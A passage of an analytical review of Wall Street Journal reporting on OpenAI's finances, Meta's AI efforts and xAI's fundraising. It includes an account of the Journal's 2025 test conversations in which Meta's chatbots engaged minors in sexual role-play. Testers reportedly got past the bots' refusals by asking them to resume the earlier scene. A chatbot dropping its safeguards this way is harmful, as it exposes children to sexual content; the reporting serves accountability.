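Friar addressed the question more directly in an interview on April 30. "We feel like we’re beating our plan at the highest level," she said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), but she did not want to claim that "we hit on absolutely everything". OpenAI declined to give revenue numbers. If Friar could have denied the misses outright, she probably would have, because the story had annoyed OpenAI so much and was only three days old.

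Jim Cramer, who hosts a stock-market programme on CNBC, dismissed the Journal's story as a recycled hit job timed to rattle AI stocks before earnings season, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Report Misses Targets Before AI Earnings Season*. The story was partly recycled. Jin acknowledged in the article that The Information had reported some of the details earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* credits The Information with reporting that ChatGPT had fallen short of its user goals and that Friar had doubts about a 2026 listing. The Journal seems to have been the first to report the worry about paying for computing and the directors' questions about Altman's deals.

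There is no good evidence for the "hit job" claim, though anyone at OpenAI who wanted lower spending or a later listing had a reason to talk to Jin that week.

The Information separately reported that OpenAI had missed a revenue target for the first quarter. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI missed its internal revenue target in the first quarter of 2026*, which appears to summarise that report, attributes the claim to one person familiar with the matter. The two accounts are consistent, since a company that misses several monthly targets is likely to miss its quarterly one, but they may share a source.

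### The share-price falls of April 28

Technology stocks fell in response to the story. Oracle closed down 4.1% on April 28, and CoreWeave, which also rents computing power to OpenAI, closed down 5.8%. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom lost between 1.6% and 4.4%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 0.9%. These are Reuters figures from RTHK's *US stocks fall over renewed AI concerns* (2026). Other articles reported losses for Oracle of about 5% to 7.7%, mainly because prices moved during the day.

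The falls show that traders found the report believable and thought it mattered, but a false story from a trusted newspaper would have had much the same effect. Traders also had other reasons to sell. Chip shares had risen more than 40% since January, and the market was coming off record highs. Four of the biggest technology companies were due to publish results the next day, and one investor told Reuters it was a good moment to take profits. Oil prices had also jumped after the United Arab Emirates announced that it was leaving OPEC, the oil exporters' group.

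### What later figures showed

The claim about users has held up best. ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled at around 900 million by the middle of the year, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. In late July The Information, citing figures OpenAI had shared internally, reported that ChatGPT was close to one billion weekly users and that the company had hoped to reach that number by the end of 2025. The Journal hired Erin Woo, one of the story's two reporters, the following month. On July 31 OpenAI announced that its models reached more than one billion active users, CTV News reported.

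Growth then picked up. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". "Collective" may include users of OpenAI's other products, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the old ChatGPT target. But on November 2 Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, gave the same number for ChatGPT alone, according to the research firm Sacra. ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users in a little over eight months. This doesn't contradict Jin, because OpenAI missed the goal's deadline by seven months, but it does show that the April story did not mark the start of a decline.

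Revenue followed a similar course, passing an annualised $40 billion in August, about double its level at the end of 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it had grown more than 20% in July alone, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. Quartz (2026) reported that Friar had told staff in late July that sales were speeding up, and that she credited the GPT-5.6 models, the coding tool Codex and a product called ChatGPT Work. The monthly targets from early 2026 remain private. The support for that part of the story is a similar report by The Information and Friar's unwillingness to deny it.

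Jin's explanation that OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic also has some support. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $30 billion in April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's $24 billion in late March. This shows that Anthropic was growing much faster, but not how many of its customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI.

OpenAI at first seemed to be heading for the quick stock-market listing Altman wanted. It filed confidentially for an IPO on June 8, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Later that month, The New York Times reported that the company was leaning toward waiting until 2027, as Quartz noted. In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or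 sooner*, which cites CNBC. That is close to the slower timetable she reportedly wanted in April. However, The New York Times gave a different reason for the delay. It reported that Altman's advisers had told him a quick listing would mean a lower valuation, and that he refused to accept less than $1 trillion.

Friar's largest worry, about paying for computing, was a forecast that can't yet be judged. Palazzolo reported in *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* that by the end of September OpenAI was planning to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion. That is nearly fifty times the valuation Jin and Kruppa reported in January 2023. If OpenAI can raise money on those terms, it can pay its suppliers for some time, but it still depends on investors to do so.

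### News Corp's contract with OpenAI

On May 22, 2024, News Corp, which owns the Journal, announced a multiyear agreement that lets OpenAI show material from the Journal and other News Corp publications in its answers and use it to improve its products. The Journal reported that the contract could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in cash and partly as credits for using OpenAI's technology.

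News Corp's contract with OpenAI is worth about $50 million a year, well under 1% of News Corp's revenue. It makes up a larger share of profit, because selling articles the company has already paid for costs very little. The contract also gives News Corp a small direct interest in OpenAI's ability to pay its bills, which Jin's story called into question.

The Journal normally discloses the contract in its articles about OpenAI, in a sentence that mentions the two companies' licensing partnership but not its value. Low's copy of the April 2026 article lacks the sentence, but bloggers often trim such lines, so this is weak evidence that the Journal left it out.

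The published stories give little sign that the contract softened the coverage. The Journal's stories on the watermarking tool, the GPT-4o safety tests and Altman's dismissal all came out after News Corp signed the contract. Jin's report later contributed to a fall in the shares of OpenAI's main suppliers. An editor trying to protect the partnership would have had good reason to stop any of these stories.

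The evidence is incomplete because pressure from an owner would show mostly in stories that an editor never assigned or quietly dropped, which outsiders cannot count. Comparing the Journal with its main competitor, The New York Times, doesn't settle the matter either, because the Times has the opposite conflict of interest. It sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission.

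## How the Journal reported on Meta and xAI

The Journal's reporting on Meta's AI grew out of an older investigation of its social networks. In September 2021 the paper began publishing the Facebook Files, a series led by Jeff Horwitz about what Facebook, as Meta was then called, knew about the harm its products caused. The Harvard Gazette (2021) counted 14 parts. The series drew on screenshots of more than 20,000 internal documents, most of them from Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, according to Harvard Magazine (2024). The documents exposed lax rules for VIPs and the company's research on how Instagram affected teenagers. The series won a George Polk Award and a Gerald Loeb Award.

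### How Horwitz won Haugen's trust

In late 2020 Horwitz messaged Facebook employees on LinkedIn, and for a month nobody answered. KTVZ's *How a LinkedIn message paved the way for 'The Facebook Files'* recounts that Haugen first got in touch that December, on the day Facebook dissolved the team that dealt with election interference. She had worked on the same problems and took the decision as a sign that the company would not fix them on its own.

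She then vetted him by reading his earlier stories, particularly those on Facebook's role in violence in India. She told The New York Times that she had "auditioned" him for a while (quoted in Roush, 2021).

The two described the rest on stage in 2022, and *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022) is the transcript. Horwitz said the Journal's standards did not let him tell her to do any particular thing, and that he could not promise her it would be all right. But he agreed that he had pushed her. In spring 2021 she learned that Facebook did not let staff live in Puerto Rico, where she had just moved, so she had about a month left inside its systems. Horwitz flew out and helped her work out which questions the documents still had to answer. The distinction between pushing a source and telling her what to do is a fine one, because a source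 who knows what a reporter wants to find out can usually guess which files to open.

Haugen and the Journal later fell out to some extent. She had allowed the Journal to publish the documents in full, but it did not want to, and she also wanted outlets in other languages to have them. By October 2021 she had shared them with a group of other outlets.

Horwitz said the series made former employees more willing to talk to him despite their confidentiality agreements, partly because he could tell them he had already seen their work. But Marketplace's *The ins and outs of reporting on Facebook* (2024) reported that covering the company had become harder since 2021. Both can be true if former employees talk more freely while current employees can see less.

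Horwitz's next big series, "The Dark Side of Meta's Algorithms", showed that Instagram and Facebook had connected networks of paedophiles, and it won him a share of another Loeb Award, Roush noted. For a November 2023 story in the series, the Journal set up test accounts and recorded what Instagram recommended to them. Meta objected that the tests created an artificial experience that most users never have. Horwitz also used this method to test Meta's chatbots, and Meta objected on similar grounds.

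### The chatbot investigation of April 2025

The Wall Street Journal published Horwitz's article *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* on April 26, 2025. It was about Meta AI, the company's official assistant, and the many chatbot characters users had built with Meta's tools.

He first spoke to people who had worked on the chatbots. They said staff in several departments had warned that the bots would engage in sexual role-play and that Meta was not protecting minors from it. Starting in January, the Journal checked this in hundreds of test conversations over several months. It posed as users of different ages and used some accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

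Meta AI and many user-made characters took part in sexual role-play, including with users who said they were minors. Meta AI also did this in the licensed voices of celebrities, although Meta had promised the actors it would prevent this. Some of the user-made characters presented themselves as minors. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

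In an internal note that supported the tests, a Meta employee warned that the assistant would break its rules "within a few prompts" even after a user gave their age as 13. This is the strongest part of the article, because the company's testers and the newspaper's reached the same result separately.

Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative. Its spokesman said the use described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The company also said sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

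The objection is partly fair. The Journal did not report how many of its hundreds of conversations turned sexual, and a rate from testers who were trying to get past the safeguards would be weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use. But the article was about what the bots would do, and Meta did not deny that they had done it. Meta's statistic is also less reassuring than it looks. A rate of 0.02% is one in 5,000, and it counts responses rather than children, so a small number of teenagers could have had long conversations of this kind without raising the rate much.

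Meta changed its products after the Journal showed it the findings. It made a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. The teenagers' version refused to go beyond kissing, while adults could still use "romantic role-play". The Journal tested again shortly before publication and found that Meta AI still often allowed such scenes even when a user said they were underage. The limits for teenagers depended on the age registered on the account, which a child can easily falsify.

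Within three days of the report, senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that they were "appalled" by it, in a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office (2025). On May 27 the attorneys general of 28 states sent Meta six questions about the chatbots, in a letter published by the South Carolina Attorney General's Office (2025). Of the second letter's 26 footnotes, 22 cite Horwitz's article and two cite a story by Meghan Bobrowsky about Zuckerberg's hopes for AI friends. That letter shows the investigation's influence but does not independently support its findings.

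### The Reuters sequel and the court documents

In August 2025, Horwitz continued the investigation at Reuters, where he published Meta's written rules for its chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which was more than 200 pages long. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though they prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

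Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and contradicted company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. The document weakened Meta's April reply to the Journal, in which the company had blamed testers for pushing its products to extremes. In its own standards, Meta had told staff and contractors to treat some romantic conversation with children as acceptable.

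The political consequences were larger this time. On August 15 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into whether Meta's AI products harmed children and whether the company had misled the public (Hawley's office, *'Kids Deserve Protection'*, 2025). Zuckerberg turned down an invitation to testify at a hearing the next month (Hawley's office, *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children*). Meta promised that its chatbots would avoid simulating sexual attraction with minors. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. By then the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general were also investigating (Engadget, *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*, 2026).

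That month, a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general made it possible to check the most contested part of the Journal's article, its claims about Zuckerberg. Citing people familiar with the decisions, the Journal had reported that he pushed staff to loosen the chatbots' limits and at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companion bots to older teenagers. Late in 2024 he agreed to bar registered teen accounts from user-made characters. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards.

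The internal messages in the case, described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), mostly support the Journal. According to the full text reposted by LexisNexis, a summary of a February 2024 meeting recorded that Zuckerberg wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed". A month later, an employee wrote that safety staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but AI product leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

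Other messages are more favourable to Zuckerberg. According to one, he believed that the bots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers and that adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance. Stone cited this as proof that New Mexico was "cherry-picking". Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents quoted in the filing, so they are second-hand accounts, much like the Journal's. Together, they suggest that the Journal was right that he wanted looser rules, but that its article left out limits he also set.

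New Mexico also called Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, as an expert witness. He cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The product tested was reportedly unreleased, so the figure can't be compared with Meta's 0.02%. The state eventually won a $942 million judgment, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. The case was about child safety on Meta's platforms in general, and the judgment is not a ruling on the Journal's chatbot findings.

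### Bobrowsky and Meta's race to catch up

Horwitz investigated what Meta's AI did to users. Bobrowsky mostly covered whether the company could build good models at all.

On May 15, 2025, the Journal reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family. Meta had moved the planned release from April to June, and then to the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a release, and senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4 and were considering big management changes. Meta had said publicly that Behemoth already beat rival models on some tests. Bobrowsky probably wrote the story, but the copy distributed as Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) has no byline.

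The story attributes its claims to "people familiar with the matter". Some of them probably worked at Meta or had recently left, since the story describes engineers' worries and executives' frustrations. A Meta spokesman declined to comment.

Later events confirmed the story. Within a month, Meta had spent about $14 billion on a stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI group. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. It was Meta's first model since the overhaul began, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), so Behemoth had missed its autumn date as well.

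The article's evidence from inside Meta was good, but it only covered Meta. The article was less successful when it presented the company's trouble as part of a pattern at the leading AI companies. It quoted a New York University researcher who said progress was "quite small across all the labs". That claim, like Mims's forecast a year earlier, was a poor guide to what followed.

Bobrowsky, Berber Jin and Ben Cohen wrote the main story about the new group's recruitment, "Zuckerberg Leads AI Recruitment Blitz Armed With $100 Million Pay Packages," published on June 22, 2025. The encyclopedia article *Meta Superintelligence Labs* lists the story and its bylines in its references. On June 30 Bobrowsky reported that Zuckerberg had announced the group in a memo that the Journal had seen.

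A Journal feature from the same days, Dow Jones' *Mark Zuckerberg's Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (2025), gives a better idea of where the information came from. It quotes an unnamed recruit who had spoken with Zuckerberg, and describes candidates comparing offers with one another and a group chat in which he and two Meta executives discussed whom to approach. Many of the sources seem to have been researchers at other laboratories whom Meta was trying to hire. They had less reason to fear Meta than its own staff did, but a candidate negotiating a salary gains from a newspaper story about very high ones.

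Zuckerberg's memo confirmed the hiring drive almost at once, naming 11 recruits. eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* counted seven from OpenAI, while Fortune (2025) counted five.

The $100 million figure is harder to verify. Sam Altman had said publicly that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of that size, and he had an interest in making Meta look desperate. The Verge reported that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few people being hired for senior roles had such offers. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved together from OpenAI's Zurich office, wrote on X that they "did not get 100M". The Journal said plainly in its feature that not everyone on the list was offered so much, but the June 22 headline was easier to misunderstand.

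On March 3, 2026, the Journal reported, citing another internal memo, that Meta was setting up an engineering organisation to help the superintelligence group improve its models faster, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Creates New AI Unit to Accelerate Model Development*. In June it reported that Meta had repeatedly postponed letting outside developers build on Muse Spark and had no launch date, according to Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says* (2026). Bobrowsky's part in these two stories is unconfirmed.

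Meta has since partly caught up. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that on October 12 Meta launched a new family of models that it said could compete at the frontier. The Journal's stories about delays accurately described particular months, but they did not show that Meta would never catch up.

### xAI, seen mostly through its investors

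Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. None of the nine journalists covered it as a main beat. Jin and colleagues who covered finance and media reported on it for the Journal, largely as a story about money.

In the best-known example, Jessica Toonkel and Jin reported on February 10, 2025, that a group led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. The story hardly depended on anonymous sources, because Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told the Journal on the record that he had submitted the bid that day. This confirmed the bid, but the news came from Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and his side chose when to release it.

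Altman turned the offer down on X within hours and joked that OpenAI would buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. On February 12, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI kept its charitable mission and gave up its plan to become a more conventional business. OpenAI's board formally rejected the bid on February 14, and the company later called it a "sham bid" in a countersuit. In August 2025, OpenAI said in a court filing that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about helping to finance the bid, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed on. The Journal was right about the offer, but Musk and OpenAI still disagree about whether he expected the purchase to happen.

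In July 2025 the Journal reported, citing investors close to the companies, that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, would invest $2 billion in xAI. The report was an early sign of how closely Musk was tying the two businesses together, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

In November 2025 the Journal reported that xAI was raising $15 billion at a valuation of $230 billion, and that Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's fortune, had given investors the terms the night before. A week earlier, Musk had replied only "False" to a similar CNBC report. In January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than its target of $15 billion. Musk may have been disputing some detail of CNBC's report, but his reply wrongly suggested that xAI wasn't raising the money.

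In September 2025 the Journal also reported that several executives had left xAI after clashing with Birchall and another of Musk's advisers, partly over the company's finances. It again cited people familiar with the matter. The detail about private disputes suggests that the sources were former executives or people close to them, but that too is only an inference, and an investor who had heard the complaints could have passed on much of it. Turnover remained high in 2026. In February two co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced within about a day of each other that they were leaving.

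That same month the Journal reported that officials at several federal agencies had raised concerns about the safety and reliability of xAI's tools. The sources for that story were government customers. The Journal's xAI coverage includes nothing like the internal note by a Meta employee or the screenshots from Mira Murati's Slack. Investors are much more likely to know what a company is worth than how it tested a model before release.
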